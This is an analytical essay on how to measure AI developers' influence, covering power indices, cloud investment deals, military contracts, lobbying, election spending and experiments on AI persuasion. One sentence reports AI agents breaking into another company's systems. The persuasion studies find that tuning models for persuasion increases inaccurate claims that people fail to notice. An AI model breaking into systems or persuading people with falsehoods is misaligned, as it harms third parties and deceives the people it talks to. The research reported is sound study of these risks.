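Finance pays for chips and data centres, which make capable models possible. Those models may then raise productivity, although this also depends on whether organisations can absorb them and redesign their work. The chain is circular because investors provide money now in the expectation that productivity will rise later. The two accounts are compatible, since money buys data, which help to make more money, but a regulator would look for the first link in a different place under each account.

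A simple total of a developer's scores is misleading because capital can buy computing power, which can be used to train better models. If investors give Tarn $10 billion, and it buys a computing cluster and trains a better model on it, an index that scores capital, computing power and model quality could count the same investment three times. The separate scores would still be useful, because a developer can spend heavily and end up with a mediocre model, and an analyst who looked only at the total might not notice which step had failed.

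Because of the loop, an economic source of influence can also rest on a technical source that doesn't exist yet. For example, investors may fund Tarn because they expect its next model to be excellent. Herrera warns that the arrangement becomes fragile if expected productivity stays well above what AI delivers. None of his four stages is military. He presents his equations as a way to organise the argument, not as estimates.

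### A vector for each pair of actors

Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, in *The AI Power Disparity Index*, a paper for a 2025 conference on AI ethics, propose to measure relationships instead of possessions. They start from Dahl's account of power as a relation and describe A's power over B with a vector, meaning an ordered list of entries:

(bases, means, scope, degree, cost to A, cost to B)

The first four entries are Dahl's four parts of power, though he called the degree the "amount". The costs are a later addition to his scheme. For Tarn's power over the army, the base might be a planning model that officers use every day, and the means might be a threat to restrict it. The scope would be the uses that the army might give up in response, and the degree would be how much the threat raised the chance of the army giving them up. Tarn's cost would be the revenue it risked.

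The army's cost is less clear because the paper's list of dimensions describes it as the cost to B of complying with A's demands, while the accompanying diagram describes it as the cost of refusing them. Complying by giving up one use of a model might cost an army little, while refusing and having to replace the supplier might cost it a great deal, which would put Tarn in a strong position. If both costs were high, Tarn's position would be weaker. An index would need to record the two costs separately.

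Kim and colleagues think it is futile to look for one number that describes a technology company's total power over governments, organisations, individuals and communities. Even if a vector lists power over each of these separately, two companies' entries may not be comparable. One company may have more resources to use on a ministry, while another has better means of using its resources, and the vectors don't determine which company is ahead.

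They don't rule out aggregation, however. They call the index a composite indicator and say that someone could in theory combine a company's vectors into an overall profile. They leave it to a panel of experts to decide how to assess whether the measures are comparable. This postpones the hardest decision, though it may be reasonable to choose the measures before deciding whether to combine them.

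The vector separates having a resource from using it, which a list of a company's assets can't do. It doesn't separate the technical, economic, military and institutional sources of influence, because money, data, computing power, capable models and expertise are all bases and so share the first entry. An analyst would have to divide that entry by source and then identify which base each means of influence relies on.

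Military influence has no separate entry either. The paper proposes four groups of actors (academia, civil society, the technology sector and government), and the armed forces would presumably belong to government. But it allows for finer divisions, so an index could treat the armed forces as a separate actor and show each developer's power over them directly. This might be the best treatment of military influence in any of these frameworks, because it would record the armed forces' dependence on a particular supplier.

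The work would be considerable. Twenty actors form 380 ordered pairs, and six entries for each pair make 2,280 entries. Some entries, such as scope, are lists of possible actions rather than numbers.

| Framework | How it divides power | Where military influence goes |
|---|---|---|
| Singh and Reuel | Political, economic and technical mechanisms | Political |
| *The Digital Gorilla* | Economic, epistemic, narrative, authoritative and physical power | Physical, with data for targeting as spillover from epistemic |
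| Herrera | Finance, infrastructure, capability and productivity | No heading |
| Kim and colleagues | Six entries for each pair of actors | Part of a developer's power over government |

The AI Power Disparity Index remains a proposal. The paper contains no measurements, and nobody appears to have published a pilot since. Kim and colleagues recommend the Delphi method, in which experts answer questions anonymously over several rounds. After each round they see a summary of the group's views, and the process continues until their answers settle. Anonymity is useful because employees of large companies might otherwise dominate a discussion of their employers' power. The researchers also accept that any indicators would be imperfect, since a count of press releases, for instance, doesn't fully capture a company's ability to decide which topics the media emphasise.

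*Measuring What Matters* (Mushkani, 2025) pilots a related index that scores AI providers on participatory governance, inclusivity and diversity, transparency, and accountability, using evidence from websites, code repositories, outside assessments and interviews. The pilot shows that researchers can compare companies on more than their products. But the index measures how much the people affected by AI can shape it. A low score doesn't mean that a developer is influential, since a small company that ignored everyone would score badly and still have very little power.

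Data on the technical source of influence may also be getting harder to find. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds that the most capable systems are the least transparent, and that developers increasingly withhold training code, dataset sizes and parameter counts. An index would therefore have the largest gaps for the developers that people most want to compare.

### What indices of national power predicted

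Political scientists have scored the power of countries for decades, and they can check the scores against a long record of wars and disputes. Their standard measure, the Composite Index of National Capability, is the average of a country's shares of six world totals: population, urban population, iron and steel production, energy consumption, military spending and military personnel. A country with shares of 12%, 6%, 3%, 3%, 2% and 10% would score 6%.

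Researchers often compare two countries using the capability ratio, which is one country's score divided by the sum of both scores. Carroll and Kenkel (2019), in *Prediction, Proxies, and Power*, found that this ratio predicts the outcomes of militarised disputes barely better than random guessing. They used machine learning to build a new score from the same data that predicted outcomes better by an order of magnitude.

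The underlying data therefore contained much more information about who would prevail than the ratio did. Averaging the components gives one percentage point of the world's steel the same weight as one percentage point of its soldiers, whatever else a country has. A machine-learning model can give the components different weights and let the value of one depend on the others. But the ratio's predictions were close to guessing, so a model that improves on them by this much may still fail to predict many disputes, and a good prediction doesn't show how much of a victory was due to steel.

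Beckley (2018), in *The power of nations*, argues that standard indicators exaggerate the power of poor countries with large populations because they count what a country has but ignore what it costs to run the country. He instead multiplies GDP by GDP per head. If two countries have equal GDP but one has ten times as many people, the one with fewer people scores ten times as high.

Britain won the Opium Wars with a force of 7,000 against China's 800,000 troops, although China's economy and defence budget were more than twice the size of Britain's. Multiplying GDP by GDP per head puts Britain far ahead of China, which is consistent with that outcome, even though Britain's total GDP never overtook China's.

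Beckley reports that his approach predicts the outcomes of wars and disputes involving great powers over the past 200 years more accurately than the usual gross indicators. It also improves the fit of most of the studies he re-examined from leading journals. The second result is weaker evidence because fit measures how well a model matches the data used to build it. Neither result shows whether his measure would outperform Carroll and Kenkel's score.

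His formula also differs from the idea behind it. ISSF's *Roundtable 11-11 on Unrivaled*, a scholarly discussion of his book, explains that Beckley describes a balance sheet on which he subtracts each country's liabilities from its assets. His formula instead multiplies two numbers, one of which, GDP per head, stands in for efficiency. It may predict well because rich countries have better weapons and organisation, even if the costs of a large population matter less than he thinks.

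The distinction between gross and net resources probably applies to AI developers. A company that spends all of its enormous revenue on computing power may have less to spend on influencing a ministry than a smaller company with a comfortable profit. But copying the formula would be rash, since nobody has tested anything similar on companies.

Multiplication also magnifies errors. Kitchen (2026) notes in *Methods of National Power Analysis* that Nigeria's GDP rose by 89% overnight in 2014 because statisticians updated how they calculated it. The change did not make Nigeria almost twice as powerful. With the same population, GDP multiplied by GDP per head would have risen to about 3.6 times its previous value.

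Spending has similar problems as a measure. Kitchen points out that cost overruns and corruption raise a defence budget without adding capability, and that this year's budget leaves out weapons bought earlier. A developer's spending on chips could likewise rise because chip prices rose, and would leave out the cluster it finished last year. Kitchen also asks whether rank, the size of the gap or distance from the frontier determines who has the advantage. If ministries listen only to whoever has the best model, a developer in second place may gain little by being close behind.

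Kitchen shares Baldwin's doubts about converting one resource into another, and objects to any single score for national power because there is no common standard for comparing different resources. He allows that a single score might work if one issue dominated international politics, but none does. A study of AI developers can meet this condition by limiting itself to one issue, such as how many public offices adopt Tarn's preferred test for new models. That count is a single number in a meaningful unit, but it applies only to that decision.

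### What an average assumes

The choice of formula can decide which developer an index ranks as more powerful. Suppose that two developers, A and B, have these invented scores out of 100:

| | Technical | Economic | Military | Institutional | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 60 | 10 | 40 | 50 | 38 |
| B | 50 | 50 | 50 | 45 | 48.75 | 49 |

A ranks ahead by the arithmetic mean (the sum of the four scores divided by four), but B ranks well ahead by the geometric mean (the fourth root of their product).

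With the arithmetic mean, strength in one source can fully offset weakness in another. A's lead of 40 points on the technical source cancels B's lead of 40 on the military source, and A wins on the remaining two. An extra 10 points on any source raises the mean by 2.5, whatever the other scores are. Using the arithmetic mean to measure influence therefore assumes that the sources are separable in amount.

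With the geometric mean, a high score on one source only partly offsets a low score on another. An extra 10 points on the military source would raise A's mean by about 7 and B's by about 2, while an extra 10 points on the technical source would raise A's by only 1. The formula therefore builds in interaction, because the effect of each source depends on the others. It also gives a score of zero to any developer with a zero on one source, so a company with no military ties would be rated as having no influence.

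Weights can matter as much as the formula. Kim and colleagues plan to follow a ten-step procedure from a 2008 handbook on composite indicators by the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. The sixth step is weighting and aggregation, and the seventh is testing how sensitive the results are to such choices. The ranking of A and B would fail that test. A leads on the arithmetic mean when all four sources are weighted at 25%, but B leads if the military weight rises to 28% and the other three sources share the rest equally. It is hard to imagine an argument that could show 25% is correct and 28% is wrong.

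Equal weights don't avoid this choice, because they count a point from one source the same as a point from any other. The ranking can also depend on how each score is scaled. If the top of the technical scale were a model twice as good as any that exists, the technical scores would halve, to 45 for A and 25 for B. B would then lead on the arithmetic mean by 42.5 to 38.75, although neither company had changed. B would still lead on the geometric mean, because halving every technical score reduces every geometric mean by the same proportion.

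Tarn's 100 public offices show how far both formulas can be from actual influence. The table gives Tarn a score of 100 for each source it has and zero for each it lacks:

| Tarn's sources | Offices won | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model only | 20 | 25 | 0 |
| Army's reliance only | 0 | 25 | 0 |
| Model and money | 60 | 50 | 0 |
| Money and advisory seat | 25 | 50 | 0 |
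| Model, army's reliance and advisory seat | 50 | 75 | 0 |
| All four | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The arithmetic mean gives the same score to two pairs of sources, although one pair wins 60 offices and the other wins 25. Different weights could give those pairs different scores, but no weights could reproduce the whole column of office counts, because a weighted sum leaves out the offices that sources win only in combination. The geometric mean gives every incomplete combination the same score.

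A better formula would have to be based on outcomes. Carroll and Kenkel could look for one because historians had recorded who prevailed in many disputes. The equivalent for AI developers, which nobody appears to have compiled, would be a list of government decisions showing what each developer wanted, what resources it had at the time and what the government did.

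## What records of investment, contracts and lobbying show

Nobody has compiled such a list of decisions, but companies must disclose a good deal about their finances. Share prospectuses, contract announcements, lobbying reports and election filings record who paid whom, how much, and sometimes what the payer received in return. Many of these records describe an exchange of one source of influence for another, which makes them good evidence of conversion. They are weaker evidence of influence itself, because a payment to a lobbyist doesn't show what an official would have done without the lobbying.

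### Investments that come back as cloud spending

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can demand internal documents from companies, and in January 2024 it used this power on Microsoft, Amazon, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Its staff reported a year later in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025). They examined three partnerships in which a cloud company, which rents out computing power, had invested in an AI developer. The sums come from public reports:

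| Partnership | Investment | Developer's commitment to spend on the investor's cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | $13.75 billion | "Billions" |
| Amazon and Anthropic | $8 billion | At least $4 billion, leaving out any commitment after the second $4 billion |
| Google and Anthropic | $2.55 billion | At least $3 billion |

In what the staff call circular spending, a cloud company pays for a stake in a developer, and the developer agrees to spend a large part of the money on that company's data centres. One cloud company claimed publicly that separate teams had negotiated the investment and the spending commitment. But internal documents suggested that several of the companies saw the two as linked, and one cloud company listed the chance of a large cloud commitment first among its reasons for its partnership. Another document described the risk as limited, because the company could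 resell the machines' capacity or use it internally if the developer ran out of money.

The contract turns an economic source of the developer's influence into a technical one by requiring it to spend this money on computing power from one seller. Money is normally a company's most flexible resource, but the developer can't spend this part of it on lawyers or former officials.

According to the FTC's staff, the cloud companies that invested in AI developers received access to the developers' research and intellectual property as well as shares, and at least one partnership allowed employees to work inside the partner company. One cloud company planned to train its own models on the output of its partner's models. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in 2023 that if OpenAI disappeared, Microsoft had the people, computing power, data and rights to continue the work. Microsoft therefore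 also held some of the technical sources of influence that an analyst would credit to OpenAI.

Some investors also gained a say in how the developers they funded did business. At least one investor had a right to advance notice of important decisions. At least one developer could not release a new model through its own service before offering it on its partner's cloud. The staff removed or blurred many confidential details, so it is often unclear which company had which right.

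The deals have since become much larger. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) reports that when Anthropic filed a prospectus for a share sale on 26 October 2026, Amazon had invested about $18 billion in the company and Google about $23 billion. Anthropic has committed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon through 2036 and $114.5 billion with Google through 2033, whether or not it uses the computing capacity. Amazon also agreed to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, according to Rallies' *Amazon Eyes $200B CapEx and Deepens AI Stakes with $50B OpenAI Commitment*. Amazon says that OpenAI will use about two gigawatts of capacity built on Trainium, Amazon's own AI chip, starting in 2027.

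In the Anthropic deals that the FTC's staff examined, the spending commitments were roughly equal to the investments, where the two can be matched. By October 2026, Anthropic's commitments were about six times what Amazon had invested and five times what Google had. Most of that money has to come from customers, lenders or new shareholders, even if Amazon and Google invest the further $35 billion they have conditionally promised. Some of the lending doesn't appear as Anthropic's debt. In one deal, a company created for the purpose raised $35 billion to buy chips and rent them to Anthropic, and the chipmaker Broadcom guaranteed most of the debt.

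### One deal in two sets of books

Amazon's investment in Anthropic can count as both an economic and a technical source of influence. According to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, Amazon invested the first $8 billion between 2023 and 2025 by buying convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. In early 2026 Amazon exchanged some of the notes for non-voting preferred stock (Calcbench, *Amazon Offers Glimpse Into AI Investments*, 2026). By then the investment was worth about $74 billion on paper, according to Fortune (2026).

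The rise in Anthropic's value added about $16.8 billion to Amazon's pre-tax income in the first quarter of 2026, according to The Next Web's *Amazon’s best quarter in years*. Sapariya, Ambhore and Savla (2026) found that Amazon had $53.4 billion of non-operating income in the second quarter, mostly from Anthropic. Anthropic had to record a loss when its value rose, because accounting rules treat an increase in the value of the notes its investors hold as a loss for the company. Such changes made up $72.4 billion of Anthropic's $80.7 billion net loss in the first half of 2026. The two companies' totals cover different sets of investments, so they don't have to match.

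Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, about 14 times the figure for a year earlier, and it had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments. Judged by net income, the company would have seemed close to ruin, so net income is a poor measure of the economic source of its influence.

| Part of the deal | Amazon's books | Anthropic's books | Source for Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
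| Convertible notes | Asset | Debt | Economic |
| Rise in the notes' value | Profit | Loss | Economic, if it helps to raise more money |
| Payments for computing power | Revenue | Expense | Technical |
| $110 billion commitment | Future revenue | Obligation | Technical, once Amazon delivers |

To avoid double counting, an analyst can record a dollar as economic when Anthropic receives it and as technical once Anthropic spends it on computing power. This is difficult because Anthropic uses the same chips to serve customers and to train models. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) calculates that less than a third of the company's $8.9 billion computing bill for the half-year went on serving customers, while at least $5.9 billion went on training, research and internal use. Anthropic describes its computing power as one shared resource and doesn't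 disclose how it decides the split.

Cape Fear Advisors describe one part of the financing, a credit facility that becomes available as Amazon meets targets for delivering computing power. Anthropic can borrow more because it has received more capacity. Under the loan's terms, the technical and economic sources of its influence therefore grow at the same time, and they cannot be causally separated while the facility lasts.

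Amazon's investment in Anthropic has not given it a matching share of the votes. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its strategic business partners mainly hold shares without voting rights. A company owned by the seven founders will have 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and an independent trust can elect a majority of the board. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders will largely run the company, since they and the employees together can overrule the trust. But Amazon, Google and Microsoft can affect Anthropic without votes. Customers who bought Claude through the three companies' cloud marketplaces provided 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023, and all three companies also offer competing models.

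### Economic power on its own

Competition law already treats economic power separately from the other kinds, and the main advantage is that the questions become manageable. An authority can ask whether a deal shuts out rivals or traps a customer without estimating anyone's total influence. The FTC's staff listed three effects to watch for:

- Other developers might find it harder to get computing power or engineers.
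- A developer might find it too expensive to move to another cloud.
- A cloud company might use confidential information about a developer to build competing products.

An official who can demand contracts and internal emails can investigate all of these, but nobody who studies lobbying has that power. Still, the FTC staff presented them only as possibilities and said their report was not a formal legal or economic analysis. Lina Khan, the FTC's chair at the time, went further, saying the report sheds light on how such partnerships "can create lock-in". Two commissioners dissented in part (Ferguson, 2025, *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*).

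A regulator who looks only at markets will miss economic power being converted into other sources of influence. Microsoft gave up its observer seat on OpenAI's board in 2024, while competition authorities were examining the partnership. A spokesperson said that Microsoft would still receive information from OpenAI and that there would be regular meetings with stakeholders, so Microsoft apparently kept much of the access that came with the seat.

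Market tests also don't measure how money strengthens a developer's other sources of influence. Much of the effect of Tarn's money, for example, comes from making its model and advisory seat more effective, which has little to do with whether Tarn overcharges its customers. A competition authority could clear a company with great influence over ministries, or break up one with almost none.

Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) reports that OpenAI has lobbied for antitrust protection for exchanges of information between competitors. Rivals could use such exchanges to warn each other about dangerous failures or to agree on prices. An authority that considers only economic power has good reason to forbid them and no way to weigh the value of the warnings against the risk of price-fixing, so its decision may also reduce safety.

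### What a Pentagon contract is worth

On 14 July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI to help develop systems in which AI agents carry out tasks for the military. Each contract allowed the Pentagon to pay up to $200 million, but the company could receive much less.

Even the full $200 million is small for these companies. It equals about 4% of Anthropic's 2025 revenue of $4.6 billion, and less than two days' revenue by the second quarter of 2026, when Anthropic's quarterly revenue was $11.6 billion. Neither the contract's share of revenue nor its dollar value is a good measure of military influence. The share fell because Anthropic sold more software to businesses, and would have fallen even if its military work had not changed. The dollar value is the same for all four companies, including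 Anthropic, whose relations with the Pentagon broke down within months over the permitted uses of its models.

The price of a contract also doesn't show how much the armed forces depend on the supplier. A cheap licence for a model that officers use to choose targets could create far more dependence than an expensive one for a model that drafts emails. The Pentagon's internal portal has offered a choice of three companies' models since August 2026, and this is a better guide to that dependence than the 2025 contract ceilings.

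A developer's own contract may also leave out much of the military's use of its models. The CDAO said it was providing models to commands and headquarters staff through a workspace run on software from another company, Ask Sage. It was also providing models within its data platforms, such as the Maven Smart System. An officer could rely on a developer's model every day through one of these without adding anything to the $200 million contract.

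A small government contract can be valuable to a developer for reasons other than its revenue. PYMNTS's *AI Regulations Bring Deluge of Lobbying Efforts to DC* (2025) reports that Tony Samp, a lobbyist whose clients include OpenAI, called the US government a "public validator" of new technology as well as a potential customer. A hospital or a foreign ministry may trust a model more because the Pentagon uses it. The contract would then add to the developer's recognised authority, which is part of the institutional source of its influence, and lead to sales that defence budgets don't record.

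### Lobbying reports

US companies report their federal lobbying spending every quarter. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI spent $2.22 million and Anthropic $3.53 million, according to Financial Times figures in Fakti's *AI firms spend record amounts on lobbying in US* (2026). From July to September, Anthropic spent another $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, both records. Older technology companies had spent this much for years. Microsoft has spent at least $2 million in every quarter since 2021 and Google regularly spends more than $3 million, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent record sums on lobbying in the US* (2026).

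These lobbying amounts are tiny for companies of this size. For every dollar Anthropic spent on lobbying in the first half of 2026, it took in $4,600 of revenue and spent about $2,500 on computing power. But the amount spent on lobbying is a poor guide to its value, because officials' attention has no market price. Lobbying may still have been among the most effective things Anthropic paid for.

Lobbying totals and trends also vary by source. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, put third-quarter lobbying by OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia at about $7.5 million, but the companies' own reports add up to $5.79 million. Infobae attributes the gap to different accounting definitions, with Nvidia using one from the tax code and the other two using the one in the lobbying law. The figures for 2026 imply that OpenAI's spending nearly doubled in a year, but the Financial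 Times had earlier put its spending for the first half of 2025 at $1.8 million, which would make the increase 23%.

A lobbying report lists the subjects lobbied on as well as the amount spent. Anthropic's latest covers children's online safety, export controls, electricity costs for data centres, and President Trump's order to rename AI "superintelligence". Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist quoted in PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026), describes AI as an export, an infrastructure project, a defence purchase and a liability problem all at once. A lobbyist may raise all of these subjects in one meeting, and the report gives no way to divide the fee between them. Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) notes that listing a bill doesn't show whether the company supported every part of it, and that spending alone doesn't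 show that any public decision changed.

High spending on lobbying may even be a sign of weak influence. The release of new models was one of the main subjects of lobbying in 2026, after the government stopped the launch of Anthropic's Fable model over cybersecurity concerns. OpenAI lobbied on cybersecurity tests after its agents broke into another company's systems in July. Both companies had reason to spend more because officials were already inclined to act against them.

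### Election money

AI developers and their executives and investors also funded 2026 election campaigns on both sides of the argument about regulation. Leading the Future, a political group that wants light regulation, has raised $125 million from donors including Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Public First Action, which wants more government oversight of AI, has raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. Both figures are from Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026).

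Leading the Future spent at least $54 million on the midterm elections and Public First more than $63 million, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Much of this money paid for opposite aims, so adding the two figures together as the AI industry's political spending would be misleading. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) cites an analysis by The Intercept that found the two networks spent $50.7 million in primaries. Only 5% of their direct spending went to contested races in the general election. Leading the Future also has a nonprofit arm that can pay for issue advertisements without naming its donors, so outsiders can't be sure of the full amount.

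Brockman's donations are hard to attribute to OpenAI. He gave the money himself, but it would be strange to describe the company's influence without considering his position there. OpenAI's employees evidently saw a connection, since their objections led him to drop a planned second donation of $25 million.

Election results are also a poor measure of influence. Of the 48 congressional candidates that Leading the Future backed, 41 won, compared with 10 of the 17 that Public First backed. But many of Leading the Future's candidates were in safe seats and would have won anyway. It could have matched its 85% success rate by donating to candidates who led in the polls, just as Dahl's chameleon senator ends up on the winning side by predicting how the Senate will vote and voting the same way.

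Winning candidates may not do what their donors want. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who became Florida's governor-elect and supported state AI rules that the group's funders oppose. By Dahl's measure, the group had no visible influence over him on that issue.

Campaign money might change the votes of lawmakers who expect it to be used against them, even if it rarely changes an election. Transformer's *A deal not worth making* argues that Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's political group, got its reputation in roughly this way, since the evidence that it swung elections is weak and its influence was mostly marketing. After the 2026 results, Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, predicted that members of Congress would be more frightened of voters than of the industry's money. But a group that wants to stop legislation needs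 to frighten fewer members than one that wants to pass it, since most bills need 60 votes in the Senate.

### New York's RAISE Act

Money, access and expertise may all have affected the RAISE Act, New York's law on advanced AI models. Its sponsor, state assembly member Alex Bores, was also running for Congress. In late 2025, Think Big, Leading the Future's arm for Democratic races, spent $118,350 opposing his campaign. Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight* recounts that shortly after Think Big's advertisements began, there were reports that Governor Kathy Hochul was considering weakening the bill. Josh Vlasto, one of Leading the Future's two leaders, once worked for former New York governor Andrew Cuomo.

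It is tempting to conclude that the advertisements worked. But they were aimed at voters in a congressional district, not at the governor, and she may have had doubts about the bill before they started. The public record contains little about the other two kinds of influence:

| | On record | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| Money | $118,350 spent against Bores's campaign | Whether it affected the governor's view of the bill |
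| Access | A group leader's old job with a former governor | Who met the governor's staff, and when |
| Expertise | Nothing in the election filings | What companies told officials about the bill's likely effects |

Expertise could be the most important of these. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) points out that policymakers who know they don't understand a technology ask those who do, often the dominant companies. If an official weakens a bill because a developer's engineers call it unworkable, the developer's influence comes from its technical expertise, and it doesn't need to pay anyone. If the engineers were right, the official might have reached the same conclusion with independent advice.

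Researchers can learn about some of this by interviewing people who were involved. In an early study, *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), cited in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), Wei, Ezell, Gabrieli and Deshpande interviewed 17 experts about how AI companies influence policy. Interviews can uncover conversations that filings don't record. But an expert who saw a developer argue for a change that later happened still has to guess whether it would have happened without the developer's argument.

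Most of the spending against Bores came after New York had adopted the act, so it can't explain the law's wording. Think Big eventually spent about $8 million, and Bores lost his primary in June 2026 even though Public First had spent $15 million to help him. Think Big's spending may have been a warning to other legislators, but if so, it had mixed success. Manny Rutinel and Scott Wiener, who wrote AI laws in Colorado and California, both won seats in Congress that November.

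To measure the effect of the first advertisements on the governor, an analyst would need to know how likely she was to weaken the bill without them. Dated drafts and records of her staff's meetings would help show whether her doubts came before the advertisements, but they wouldn't provide a comparison case in which the advertisements never ran. Researchers came closer to such a comparison in a randomised test of donations and access.

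## Experiments and simulations that vary one input

Donors may get more meetings with legislators simply because people give money to politicians who already agree with them. A researcher can rule this out by choosing at random which officials hear about a donation, because the officials who don't hear about it show how often donors would get meetings anyway.

### Donors and access to Congress

Kalla and Broockman (2016), in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, ran such a test with CREDO Action, a liberal campaigning organisation. In the summer of 2013, CREDO asked the offices of 191 members of the US House of Representatives for meetings about a bill to ban a chemical. These were all the members of one party who had not already cosponsored the bill. In each district, about a dozen CREDO members who had given money to political campaigns agreed to attend.

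CREDO sorted the offices into groups of three with similar voting records and districts. One office in each group, chosen at random, received an email that described the visitors as "local campaign donors". The other two received the same email with the visitors described as "local constituents".

| Most senior person offered | "Constituents" | "Donors" |
|---|---|---|
| Member of Congress | 2.4% | 7.8% |
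| Member or chief of staff | 2.4% | 12.5% |
| Any senior official | 5.5% | 18.8% |
| Anyone at all | 43.3% | 48.4% |

The difference in the last row could easily be due to chance, but those in the second and third rows would rarely arise that way. Mentioning donations therefore affected who came to the meeting more than whether there was one. On Dahl's measure, it raised the probability of seeing someone senior by 0.13. Of the 64 offices that heard about donors, 12 offered a senior official, compared with 7 of the other 127, so this estimate rests on small numbers.

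The emails didn't name the visitors or suggest that they had given the legislator money. An office may have hoped for a future donation, or wanted to keep one from going to an opponent. Money can therefore bring access to legislators who never received any of it, and election filings would not show this. Kalla and Broockman compare counting only the money spent to counting only the robberies in which someone fires a gun.

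The experiment varied what offices knew about the donations, not the donations themselves. Some staff might have taken the word "donors" as a sign that CREDO cared more about this bill than about others.

The experiment also provides little evidence about policy. Only nine legislators cosponsored the bill during the study, an equal share of each group, and several of them had never answered the emails. The House never voted on the bill. With so few cosponsors, the equal shares are weak evidence for or against an effect. Kalla and Broockman therefore showed that economic resources can produce access, but not that the access changed a decision.

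A leading AI developer would probably gain less from being known as a donor than CREDO's members did. Senior officials rarely met people like those members, but many officials already want to meet the head of a company like Tarn. The result may apply better to small campaign groups that a developer funds.

### Model size, later training and instructions

Researchers have also run experiments on the technical source, mostly by measuring how well AI models persuade people. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults each discuss political issues with one of 19 models, which tried to move them towards a particular position. Participants rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The researchers measured persuasion as the difference between these participants'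 final ratings and those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

The researchers varied the model's size, the training it received after its initial training on text, and the instructions it followed during the conversation. For some models they added a *reward model*, a second model that predicted which of at least 12 possible replies would shift the person's opinion most, and the system sent that reply.

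| Change | Persuasion (points) | Share of claims rated accurate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times as much computation in initial training | +1.6 | Higher, where later training was the same |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of August 2024 version | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Instructions to argue with facts and evidence | +2.3 | −16 for the newer GPT-4o |
| Reward model, added to open models | +2.3 | −2.2 |
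| Training open models on persuasive conversations | +0.3, possibly chance | +4.9 |

The two versions of GPT-4o were thought to be the same size, so the 3.5 points came from OpenAI's later training. This is slightly more than the 3.2 points the researchers' trend predicts from a hundredfold increase in computation. A cap on Tarn's chips might therefore do little to limit how persuasive its models become. Small developers can use some of these methods too. Adding a reward model to a version of Llama small enough to run on a laptop raised its persuasive effect from about 6 points to 9, which matched the older GPT-4o.

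Across the study, 81% of the models' claims were accurate. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions had an effect of 15.9 points, with about 30% of claims inaccurate. The false claims were probably a by-product of making more claims. When the researchers told one model to use made-up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

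The experiments also tested whether the effects of different parts of the technical source add together. The researchers gave open models the reward model, the training on persuasive conversations, both or neither, and found no significant interaction. However, the training alone had almost no effect, so there was little for the reward model to combine with. The model and its instructions did interact, since the newer GPT-4o's lead over the older version was largest when both versions had instructions to use facts and evidence. An analyst therefore can't always estimate the combined effect of two technical improvements by adding their separate effects.

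### AI against expert persuaders

A year later, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled persuaders who had money at stake. Its four experiments had 6,923 participants, who did not know whether they were chatting with a person or an AI. The AI models shifted opinions by 8.2 points more than ordinary people, 5.6 more than the best performers in a persuasion tournament, 5.9 more than professional canvassers, and 4.6 more than elite debaters, four of whom had been world champions.

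Forty-three of the debaters then spent about eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. They still lost to the AI by 4.1 points.

Much of the AI's advantage came from how fast it wrote. It normally replied in under a second with about 294 words, while the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' pace and length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. This test applies the loss-when-removed method to one part of the technical source, and by that measure speed and length contributed 4.2 points.

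The participants were poor at noticing false claims. How strongly they felt that a persuader had lied was almost unrelated to the share of the persuader's claims that were inaccurate. A developer could therefore make its models more persuasive but less accurate without quickly losing the public's trust, at least in conversations like these.

In the last experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised donations by an average of 21.3 pence compared with a control conversation, and professional canvassers raised them by 6.6 pence. This is evidence that AI can change what people do as well as what they say, although very little money was at stake.

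Most of these effects faded. In a follow-up in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about political issues, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable, and there was no detectable effect on a new donation decision.

The experiments isolate the technical source well because reach and authority stayed the same while the researchers changed the model. The researchers recruited participants and paid them to talk, so the AI didn't need customers, advertising or a popular app. They also hid whether the persuader was an AI, so the developer's name and reputation couldn't help or hurt.

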